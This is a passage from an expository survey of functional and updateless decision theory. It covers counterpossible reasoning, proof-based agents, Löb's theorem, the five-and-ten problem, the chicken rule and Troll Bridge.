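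An example from the philosopher David Vander Laan, cited in Kocurek's survey, gives this ranking some support. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms for whole numbers and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. It seems natural to say that if the program printed that word, the axioms would be inconsistent. We assume that the program is working properly, so we imagine that the axioms are inconsistent, which is impossible, rather than that the computer is broken, which is possible. TDT likewise assumes that if Andy took both boxes, it would be because his computation returned that answer, not because his hand slipped.

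Keeping the rest of arithmetic unchanged is harder. *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses someone who answered 11 when asked for 5 + 7 but believes that he answered 13. Critics of the trivial view say that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would still have got the sum wrong, since his answer was 11. Williamson replies that such examples fail when we think them through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 12 would be 13, and subtracting 12 from each would make 0 equal to 1, so a person with no right answers would have one. To keep their verdict, the critics must leave these consequences out of the world they imagine.

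When TDT supposes that a computation returned something else, it has to keep some consequences and leave out others. Suppose again that a player's computation works like the loop in Gauss's sum and a predictor uses the formula. To imagine the loop returning something other than 5050, the player must give up the fact that its steps lead to 5050 but keep the theorem that the two procedures agree. Both are equally provable, and similarity in general gives no reason to keep the theorem. Whoever ranks the worlds has to decide beforehand which computations should change together, so the ranking presupposes logical dependence and can't explain it.

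Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answer to one problem would stay the same if its answer to another were different. If it would change, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

The ranking can at least handle Drescher's digit of pi. If keeping unrelated arithmetic fixed takes priority over keeping what the player saw in the box, then the closest world where the player takes both boxes has the same digit and different contents. This is the right result, but we chose that priority with the case in mind.

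### What FDT's proponents concede

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". They would like an operator, written true(φ), that takes a logical sentence φ and revises the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario where φ holds. The expected value of an action *a* would then be

E(V | true(the agent's decision function returns *a*)),

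where V is the value of the outcome. They don't know how to define this operator, which is why FDT takes a finished diagram as an input.

They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although its falsity may well be a contradiction. An FDT agent also faces narrower questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. But an agent considering an output it won't return has to avoid deriving a contradiction, while mathematicians who suppose the conjecture false are glad to derive one, since that would prove the conjecture.

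Levinstein and Soares go further and concede that there is no full theory either of conditionals with logically impossible "if" parts or of similarity between algorithms, and that FDT needs a more developed theory to succeed. They add that it is clear which of these conditionals should count as true in the cases they discuss. That claim is fair where the predictor runs a copy of the agent's algorithm, provided that we grant the lock-step rule.

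Schwarz doubts that an agent who supposes a false output would still have coherent beliefs. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the output is false. The agent therefore gives probability 1 to the axioms and 0 to a conclusion that follows from them, which no ordinary probability function allows. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, and Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherence under supposition.

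### Kocurek's diagnosis

Kocurek addresses these problems in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). He is a causal decision theorist who disagrees with FDT's verdicts but grants them for the sake of discussion. He argues that FDT needs counterpossibles only under a strong assumption, and that the problem can be solved even then.

Let δ be the function that represents the agent's decision algorithm, and Δ the problem the agent faces. Kocurek writes FDT's value for an option *a* as

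FDT(Δ, *a*) = the sum over states *s* of P(*s* || δ selects *a* in Δ) × V(*a*, *s*).

The double bar means "how probable *s* would be if", and V(*a*, *s*) is the value of doing *a* in state *s*. The formula involves an impossibility only if δ always refers to the same function. The sentence "the winner might have been slower" shows the two ways a description can refer. Read *de re* (about the thing itself), it means that the runner who actually won might have run more slowly. Read *de dicto* (about whatever fits the description), it means that a slower runner might have won. On the de re reading, "if my algorithm selected both boxes" is about one particular function, whose output can't be different. On the de dicto reading, it is about whichever algorithm the agent has. Agents have different algorithms in different possible worlds, so the supposition describes something possible.

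Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings give the same results if the agent satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls *Counterfactual Robustness*. If δ is the agent's actual function and δ̂ is whichever function the agent has in a given world, the condition is

P(δ̂ = δ || δ̂ selects *a*) = P(δ̂ = δ || δ selects *a*) = 1.

An agent that satisfies this condition is certain that it would still have its actual algorithm, whichever output it supposes the algorithm returns. Kocurek thinks that people rarely satisfy the condition, because they don't know what their algorithm is. Exceptions might include someone who has had years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist completely convinced of one theory. The condition is more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and FDT's proponents originally had such agents in mind.

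Even reading the code isn't enough. A woman who knows she caught her train can still ask what would have happened if she had missed it, and a program that knows its code can likewise suppose that its code was different. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why the agent stays certain that it follows FDT whatever it supposes. TDT has its own reason for using the de re reading, since it counts a different program as a different computation.

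### Kocurek's proposal and what it leaves open

For agents that do satisfy the condition, Kocurek lists three kinds of theory that allow counterpossibles to be false. Some rank impossible worlds by similarity, and others add necessary facts to causal diagrams. He concentrates on the third, an approach he developed with Ethan Jerzak that changes how words are interpreted.

Kocurek's survey illustrates this with Pluto. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, partly because many similar objects would otherwise have qualified. "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be too" is true if we imagine a looser definition and false if we imagine a bigger Pluto. Kocurek treats an impossible supposition like the looser definition. The agent looks for combinations of an interpretation and a world in which "my algorithm selects both boxes" is true, and checks whether "box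 B is empty" is also true in them.

The approach lets him answer Schwarz's worry about probability. When an agent supposes something contradictory, its words "and" and "not" may change meaning, while the theorist describing the agent uses symbols that keep their classical meaning. The agent can then be certain of the sentence it writes as "A and not A", although a contradiction in the theorist's symbols still has probability zero. The usual axioms of probability therefore hold in the theorist's description.

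This works mathematically, but the sentences the agent reasons with no longer obey the axioms. To calculate an expected value, the agent must also describe the payoffs in words with fixed meanings. If "$1,000,000" could also change meaning, Andy would face a tie again.

Kocurek acknowledges that the theory is incomplete. The number of possible interpretations is vast, and which are reasonable depends on the context. In Newcomb's problem, one combination reinterprets Andy's algorithm as selecting both boxes and includes an empty box B, while another has the same reinterpretation and a full box B. Changing what words mean doesn't change what is in the box, so the modeller has to supply the reason for preferring the first combination, namely the link between Andy's output and the prediction.

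Kocurek suspects that no single ranking or graph suits every case, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which ones lead to the most utility across a range of typical situations. Agents trained on repeated games with a Predictor would probably learn to take one box. But training rewards only agents' choices, so two graphs that lead to the same choices in every training game would score equally well, even if a player controls a digit of pi in only one of them.

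### Supposing a different agent

The de dicto reading avoids impossibilities, which is a reason for TDT to adopt it. Schwarz similarly suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Kocurek thinks that the de dicto reading gives the verdicts that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and in the case of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. He says the same of a case in which Death has written down in advance whether to look for someone in Damascus or Aleppo. If that person had an algorithm that chose to flee to Aleppo, Death would have written down Aleppo, so they may as well stay in Damascus and avoid the journey.

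Yudkowsky and Soares reject a version of this idea that they call FDT′. An FDT′ agent considers how well it would do with each of several other decision functions, then imitates the best. They object that the Predictor predicted the agent's actual function, *d*. To keep the prediction accurate, the agent must imagine the Predictor treating *d* as if it behaved like some other function, which is again a counterpossible. This objection doesn't hold as stated if the Predictor scanned the agent, because a scan of a different agent would have found a different function. It is stronger when nobody has examined the agent.

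In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players reason identically in separate rooms. If one had a different algorithm, the other would still have the old one, so a player who reasons this way defects. She might object that the same engineer programmed them both, so if her program had been different, the other player's would probably have been different too. But a lesion that makes people smoke by shaping their decision algorithm is also a common cause. By the same reasoning, if she had an algorithm that refused cigarettes, she would probably not have the lesion.

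| | Identical players | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Reason back to the common cause | cooperate | don't smoke |
| Leave the common cause unchanged | defect | smoke |
| TDT's verdict | cooperate | smoke |

Neither way of supposing a different agent gives both of TDT's verdicts. The link between the players has to be more than a shared origin.

She could instead suppose that everyone with an algorithm equivalent to hers had a different one. This is still possible, and it changes the other player without changing the lesion. It requires a test of equivalence, and *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes one while ignoring counterpossibles. But the other player's program changes along with hers only because she has written that dependence into the supposition, not because of anything in the possible worlds themselves. The supposition also doesn't cover a Predictor with only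 a rough model of her.

Supposing a change in everyone also leads back to a case that Schwarz uses against FDT. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. If he supposes only that he is a different kind of agent, his father's choice stays the same and he can avoid the misery. But then, in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical player, he must also treat the other player's choice as settled, and defect.

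## Deriving dependence from graphs and proofs

Supposing a different output, or a different agent, only works if someone has already decided which computations change together. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein look for a procedure that could determine this from a description of a deterministic agent and its environment. They use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which, like TDT, evaluates an action by supposing that the agent's algorithm returns it.

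Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

The graphical attempt follows the same steps as TDT. A logical node A() stands for the output of the agent's algorithm. It has arrows to both players' actions, which determine the agent's utility. Setting A() to "cooperate" gives a utility of 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

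Whoever supplies the graph for this procedure has to mark the agent's node, which is difficult if the environment is described in terms of transistors or particles. They must group some of these parts into an agent, separate the algorithm from the hardware that runs it, and find everything else that runs the same algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a procedure could still recognise the opponent's algorithm if someone had written it in a different programming language or deliberately obscured it.

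Finding every copy would not be enough either. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a random variable X with an arrow to the opponent's action. Given this graph, the calculation is easy:

- cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should therefore cooperate, as it should whenever the opponent matches it more than 75% of the time. But a search for exact copies would not find this opponent.

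Whoever supplies the graph must also provide a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects the outputs of others. An algorithm defined as "do what the agent does 80% of the time" clearly changes with the output of A(), the agent's algorithm. It is much less clear how that output affects an opponent who relies on an imperfect model of the agent and never refers to A(). Soares and Fallenstein have no such rule, so the arrows in their graph must be drawn by hand, as in TDT.

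### Searching for proofs instead

The environment is a program that contains the agent. If the agent can prove what this program returns when A() = *a*, it doesn't need a graph. A proof can use the fact that two pieces of code do the same thing, however different they look, so nobody has to find the copies in advance. Soares and Fallenstein use proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

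In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. For each available action *a*, search for a proof of "if A() = *a*, then the utility is *u*".
2. Return the action with the highest proved *u*.

Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action it can prove leads to one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it first looks for a way to get 3 and finds none, because the opponent will do whatever the agent does. It then proves that cooperating gets 2, so it cooperates.

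To establish that no proof exists, the procedure needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. The oracle can settle the question because a program that searches for a proof stops only if there is one. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best action, not to write a practical program.

Even correct proofs can leave an agent worse off than a less capable opponent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game where a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it predicts people very well, so she writes 9 and expects it to adjust. The agent simulates her, proves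 that she wrote 9, and writes 1. Its proof is correct, but it gets $1 while she gets $9.

### The five-and-ten problem

A more basic problem with these proofs is that, by the principle of explosion, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So an agent that can prove it won't take an action can also prove that the action has utility u, for every value of u.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an algorithm that always returns "Low". The possible actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the algorithm doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the algorithm did return Med, the outcome would be worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it names Med as the algorithm's best action. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

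We might not mind giving bad advice to a rock, but an agent can make the same kind of mistake about its own options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe is a program U() that returns the amount the agent takes. The agent's program A() works like this:

1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of "if A() = 5, then U() = *x*, and if A() = 10, then U() = *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
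2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

It seems obvious that the agent will take the $10. But if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". PA can reason about the agent as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, since 5 is greater than 0.
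3. The agent takes the $5, so A() = 5.
4. The universe returns what the agent takes, so U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
5. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

So far, PA has proved only that P is true if PA can prove it. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that this is enough for PA to prove P. If □P means "PA proves P", the theorem states that whenever PA proves □P → P, it also proves P.

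The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and we add "not P" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA doesn't prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must then be inconsistent. "Not P" therefore contradicts PA, so PA already proves P.

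By Löb's theorem, then, P is provable, so the agent eventually finds a proof and takes the $5. P is true. PA also proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" directly from the universe's code, but this is compatible with P because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved P, even though half of P is true only because of that choice. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof a *spurious proof*. Letting the agent search for longer doesn't help, because it becomes more likely to find the spurious proof.

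The argument would fail in TDT, because TDT cuts A() off from the program that determines it. The proof search doesn't make this cut, so a proof in PA can use the agent's own code as a premise and work backwards from the supposed action.

A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem arises only because researchers use the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", and that it shouldn't be hard to find a formalism without this bug. The diagnosis is fair, but proof search was attractive because it used only ordinary logic, and another "if" would need its own rule for deciding what follows from an impossible output.

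Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the problem. *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* (Pruss, 2026) gives an example in which a coin toss will pay an agent $5 for heads and $1 for tails. The agent can leave the coin fair, which is worth $3 on average, or load it so that tails has a probability of 3/4, which is worth $2. A perfectly rational agent must leave it fair, so the probability that it loads the coin is zero. But the $2 was calculated using the probability of heads given that the agent loads the coin, and if the agent knows that it won't, that conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined.

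A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it therefore imagines being damaged, along with the other bad effects of that damage. If this is its only reason for going left, it has no good reason. Doubt about the situation doesn't block the spurious proof either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole argument on the assumption that it does.

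### Changing the search

The simplest repair is to look for short proofs first. This works in the original example because the true value of each bill follows quickly from the code of U(). But Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone could replace U() with an equivalent program that is much harder to analyse. The genuine proofs would then be long, but a spurious proof could still be short because it doesn't depend on analysing U().

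Limiting the length of proofs has a similar drawback. Vladimir Slepnev objects in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that the limit is an arbitrary constant that the agent can't derive from the universe's program. A reader suggested rejecting a conditional if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

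Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows exactly how the order of the search affects the result. His agent uses a halting oracle, so it never misses a proof, and it knows the order in which it tests possible payoffs. For each action, it keeps the first payoff that it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has kept. If we apply his theorem to the two bills, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10, we get these results:

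| First payoff tested for taking the $5 | First payoff tested for taking the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $10 | $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 |

The agent takes the $5 only when the first payoff it tests for the $10 is below both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5. In the top row, for example, PA can prove that if it proved the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would assign the $10 a payoff of $0 and leave it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent won't take the $10. If the agent tests $0 first for both bills, it takes the $10 only because ties go to the better bill.

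Benson-Tilsen proves that testing the highest possible payoff first for every action finds the best action, whatever the true payoffs are. Under this strategy, if PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, that action would immediately get the highest score. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure already has this feature because it starts with the best outcome. They explain that a proof that the agent won't take action *a* would lead it either to take *a*, which is a contradiction, or to take another action that provably gives the best outcome. The procedure can therefore misjudge an algorithm that always returns "Low" and still choose well for itself.

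### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's agent achieves the same thing with an explicit rule, which Vladimir Nesov proposed:

1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action *a*, find a *u* such that PA proves "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*".
3. Return the action with the highest *u*.

This opening step is called "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. As long as PA is sound (proves only truths), no such proof exists, so the agent can't use one to derive a false payoff for an action.

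Slepnev applies the chicken rule to Newcomb's problem. The universe's program calls A() once to fill box B and again to make the choice. From this code alone, PA proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box pays $42. The two results for one box would conflict, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The rule would then make the agent take one box, so PA would be unsound. So if PA is sound, it can prove only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

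This argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA can't prove. A stronger theory that includes this assumption can prove what the agent will do, but PA can't. If PA proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take both, and the rule would then make the agent take both.

With the oracle, the agent can find out whether PA proves any given statement, including one about what another program returns. This gives it the partial logical omniscience that Yudkowsky's definition of dependence required. But PA can't prove which action the agent will take, so the agent can suppose each action without contradicting anything PA has proved.

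Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. In a version for probabilities, the agent would immediately take any action whose probability is zero, but in one of the frameworks he considers, this might only raise the probability to an infinitely small value.

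Another approach is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three common assumptions about belief, together with sentences that refer to themselves:

- someone who believes an implication and its "if" part also believes its "then" part;
- someone who believes a statement also believes that they believe it;
- people believe every theorem.

Several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when combined with such sentences, and the paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this. A logic without Löb's theorem would block the proof in the five-and-ten problem, but it wouldn't by itself fix the evaluation of an algorithm that always returns "Low", because that mistake depends only on the rule that a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.

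### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule lets the agent consider every action, but it also gives the agent a strange reason to take one, which is that PA proved the agent wouldn't. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which this reason matters. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the purely logical version, this means that the bridge explodes if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest utility that it can prove, and PA can reason about it as follows:

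1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent would cross only if PA had also proved that crossing leads to 0 or 10.
4. PA has then proved two different utilities for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.

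By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to a payoff of −10, so the agent doesn't cross, even though the bridge is safe if PA is consistent.

Demski accepts that an agent relying on proofs won't cross, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. He objects to the agent becoming certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. It reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, much as Drescher's player seemed to control a digit of pi. Unlike Drescher's player, who had to see a full box first, this agent makes the mistake through mathematics alone.

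*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a similar universe, in which one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other pays 5. It responds to Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths could be used to identify genuine counterfactuals.

The mistake is clearer when the agent can weigh risks. In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. If it gives an action zero probability, it takes that action. Otherwise, it maximises expected utility and doesn't cross if the options tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing zero probability.

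The same argument applies if the agent thinks there is a 1% chance of this, even though crossing should then be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10), or 9.8. If PA proved that crossing leads to −10, the agent would never cross for its expected utility, so it could cross only for the reason the troll punishes. The agent therefore becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion, whatever chance it gave to the dumb reason. Demski points out that it would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001.

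Experience doesn't protect the agent either. Demski finds that the argument still works when the agent sometimes acts at random to learn what each action does, if the troll also punishes random crossings. He adds, without giving the full proof, that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. By contrast, an agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

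Random exploration also has a problem unrelated to proofs. It shows what happens when an agent does something unexpected, which can differ from what happens when the agent does the same thing as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an interviewer can read the source code of an applicant for a security guard job. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but would not be hired if it had a settled policy of stealing. The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. If a player nearly always takes one box, and the Predictor can foresee this habit but not the occasional random choice, the player gets $1,001,000 whenever it takes both, so it would learn that taking both pays more.

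### Is the reasoning on the bridge a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane, arguing that an agent that crosses only after proving the bridge safe must have proved that PA is consistent. It could do that only if PA were inconsistent, so it should expect an explosion. This is a reasonable defence of the proof-based agent, but it doesn't cover the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk.

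Demski compares the mistake to that of a chess player who sees that she can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so she rejects the sacrifice. In the discussion, Demski conceded that after a careless move it can make sense to expect more careless moves. He still rejected the circular reasoning in which a player calls a move careless only because she would play badly after it, and expects to play badly only because the move was careless.

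Another reader's diagnosis seems the best. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to cross. Pearl's interventions distinguish setting an action from observing it, while a proof of what follows "if the agent crosses" does not.

Demski concludes that spurious proofs can make agents of this kind take the $5 if they lack the chicken rule, but that agents with the rule can end up refusing to cross a safe bridge. His 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations be partly subjective, like its probabilities, and only have to satisfy a few coherence conditions. The agent could then prove that crossing implies an explosion and cross anyway, because its counterfactual value for crossing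 doesn't have to match what it has proved. This blocks the argument, but the agent can no longer use proofs to determine what depends on its choice.

Some recent work on learning agents also requires the modeller to supply this information. In game theory, someone who considers changing their strategy usually assumes that everyone else's stays the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption for agents whose policies may be functionally related. Each agent works out what would happen if it changed its behaviour by using a "dependency distribution", which specifies how likely each permitted combination of agents and environment is. With a suitable distribution, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The distribution gives every change a definite consequence, but the modeller has to specify it, as with the arrows that have the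 same role in Soares and Fallenstein's graph.

### Where proofs give the right dependence

Proof search gives the intended dependence in one setting, where the agent has the complete source code of itself and its universe, a halting oracle, and either the chicken rule or a search that starts with the best payoff. Benson-Tilsen also requires that the payoff depend only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides, and that PA be able to prove the true payoff of each action.

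In this setting, another program's output depends on the agent's if PA proves different results for it under different actions, so nobody has to draw an arrow between them in a graph. If the agent's program works like the loop in Gauss's sum and the predictor's works like the formula, a proof that they always agree is enough to make the prediction depend on the choice. The definition also correctly treats Drescher's digit of pi as independent of the choice, because PA proves the digit's true value whatever the agent does.

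Troll Bridge falls outside this setting because PA can't prove that crossing yields a utility of 10. To know whether its problem belongs to the setting, an agent may need a stronger theory than the one it uses for its proofs.

Proofs don't cover most predictors either. PA can prove what a program does, but a player rarely has the source code of a Predictor, let alone of the universe. If the code includes a random process, there may be no single payoff to prove. Slepnev's agent gives up when it can't find a provable payoff for every action. A proof could cover the opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time if the program returned expected payoffs instead of actual ones. But that opponent's program refers to the agent's output, and a rough psychological model may never refer to it.

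Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which argues for these theories, acknowledges that both approaches are incomplete. Programmers can simulate agents that cooperate or defect depending on what they can prove about each other, so some uses of proof search don't need an imaginary oracle. But Arbital accepts that the proofs only sometimes capture the intended conditional, and doubts whether TDT's diagrams can represent anything more complicated than "run this exact algorithm in two different places".

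## Deciding without arrows between logical facts

In the exchange published in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher raised the possibility that an agent might not need a causal diagram if it knew which facts would change with its output. TDT needs a method for working out which other computations would return something different if the decision computation C did. The agent then draws these dependencies as arrows and reads the effects of each choice off the diagram. Drescher asked why the agent wouldn't instead describe its whole situation mathematically and use the method to find out directly whether it would get $1,000,000 if C returned "one box". It could do the same for "both boxes" and return the output with the better result.

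Drescher argued that a diagram can't replace such a method, because the agent needs the method to draw the arrows. He didn't claim that the method exists, and he doubted that mathematical counterfactuals make sense in general. Wei Dai later agreed that the method seemed "both necessary and sufficient" and wrote that he still didn't see why TDT needed the rest.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai (2009) had already proposed a theory that works this way in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The universe is a larger program that runs S inside it. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so it considers a list of possible programs, and its utility function scores the ways they might run. The agent chooses as follows.

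1. For each possible output Y, suppose that S returns Y on input X.
2. Use a "mathematical intuition" to judge how probable each way of running the programs would then be.
3. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

In symbols, the agent picks the Y that maximises the sum of P_Y(*E*) × U(*E*) over all combinations of histories *E*, where P_Y(*E*) is the probability of *E* supposing that S returns Y.

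If we suppose that S returns Y on input X, then any program that runs S on X will receive Y. The supposition also affects programs that run something logically related to S, such as an equivalent subroutine or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. It therefore covers a predictor's shortcut as well as an exact copy of S, without anyone having to draw an arrow to either.

Dai illustrates the rule with *counterfactual mugging*, in which a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent has $100 and has just learned that the coin landed heads. If the predictor is reliable, an agent that pays ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses has $100 either way. Dai's agent pays because it still includes the run of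 the program in which the coin landed tails in its calculation. If the predictor makes mistakes, paying is still better as long as it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

The agent never lowers the probability of tails after seeing heads, so the theory came to be called *updateless*. The agent can still use evidence, because S can return different outputs for different inputs. In another of Dai's examples, the agent must give the probability that the next ball from an urn is red. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. After one red ball has come out, the output that scores best on average is 4/9, the same answer that ordinary updating gives.

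Dai also stated the rule for whole policies. To evaluate a policy T, the agent provisionally adds "S is equivalent to T" to its axioms and recalculates its probabilities. He called this an evidential form of TDT, because the agent conditions on a statement about its program, much as an evidential theorist conditions on an act. TDT itself sets the output by intervention, which cuts the output off from whatever determines it.

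Conditioning on the program's output already avoids some of EDT's mistakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. It almost always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a ray makes it do the opposite of what it decided, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent takes the $1 because taking the $100 would be evidence of a ray. Dai's agent instead considers what would happen if its program returned "take $100". That output would not be evidence of a ray, because a ray changes the agent's act but not its program's output.

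### Where the digit of pi comes back

Drescher's example with the digit of pi is easy to write as a world-program. The program computes the digit, runs S on the input "the large box is full", and fills the box if exactly one of the two tests is true. A player following updateless decision theory (UDT) sees the full box but doesn't add "exactly one of D and E is true" to its beliefs. It uses the observation only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. If its mathematical intuition assigns a 10% chance to the digit being zero on either supposition, the player takes one box, which is also the choice reached by comparing policies.

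The player therefore doesn't need Yudkowsky's rule for separating observation from proof. But this advantage comes from choosing a policy before the observation, and an agent can also do that under a theory with arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy.

The error can return through the player's mathematical intuition. Suppose the Predictor's briefing includes a theorem that the box is full, as in Drescher's reply to Yudkowsky. If the player's mathematical intuition uses this theorem, supposing "both boxes" again implies that the digit is zero. The player can avoid this by treating the briefing as part of its input X. But it has to use some theorems, or it wouldn't know that the Predictor's shortcut matches S. It therefore needs a way to tell which theorems it may use, which Yudkowsky's rule was meant to provide.

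Conditioning also lets the agent reason backwards from its output, so it can again misjudge the value of action 6, or seem to control a digit of pi that its program uses to choose. Once the mathematical intuition has computed what S returns, any other output has probability zero, and P_Y is undefined for it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some of their colleagues hope for an evidential version of FDT, but nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the logical statement being conditioned on is false.

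Dai listed the handling of logical uncertainty as an unsolved problem, along with how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. To use that program, the agent has to find where the program runs S, so it must still decide what counts as running its algorithm. UDT does not require a causal order among mathematical facts, but it still needs an account of what it means to implement an algorithm and of how to reason from an impossible supposition.

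The post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* also tries to remove the impossible supposition. In one of its proposals, the agent considers the material implications of taking an action, where "if A then B" means only "not A, or B". This needs no new logic, but if the agent can rule out an action, any claim about that action's consequences is true, as the five-and-ten problem showed. The agent also updates on what it knows, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging even though it would have wanted to promise payment before the coin toss. The other proposal treats the agent's source code as dependent on its policy, so an agent with a different policy would have had different code, which is possible. But the proposal doesn't settle whether a twin's code would have been different too.

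### Yudkowsky's reason for keeping causes

When Drescher pressed him, Yudkowsky returned to the example of the calculators. He thought there was "no other way" to represent an observer's expectation that the calculators will agree than to include a causelike node for the answer.

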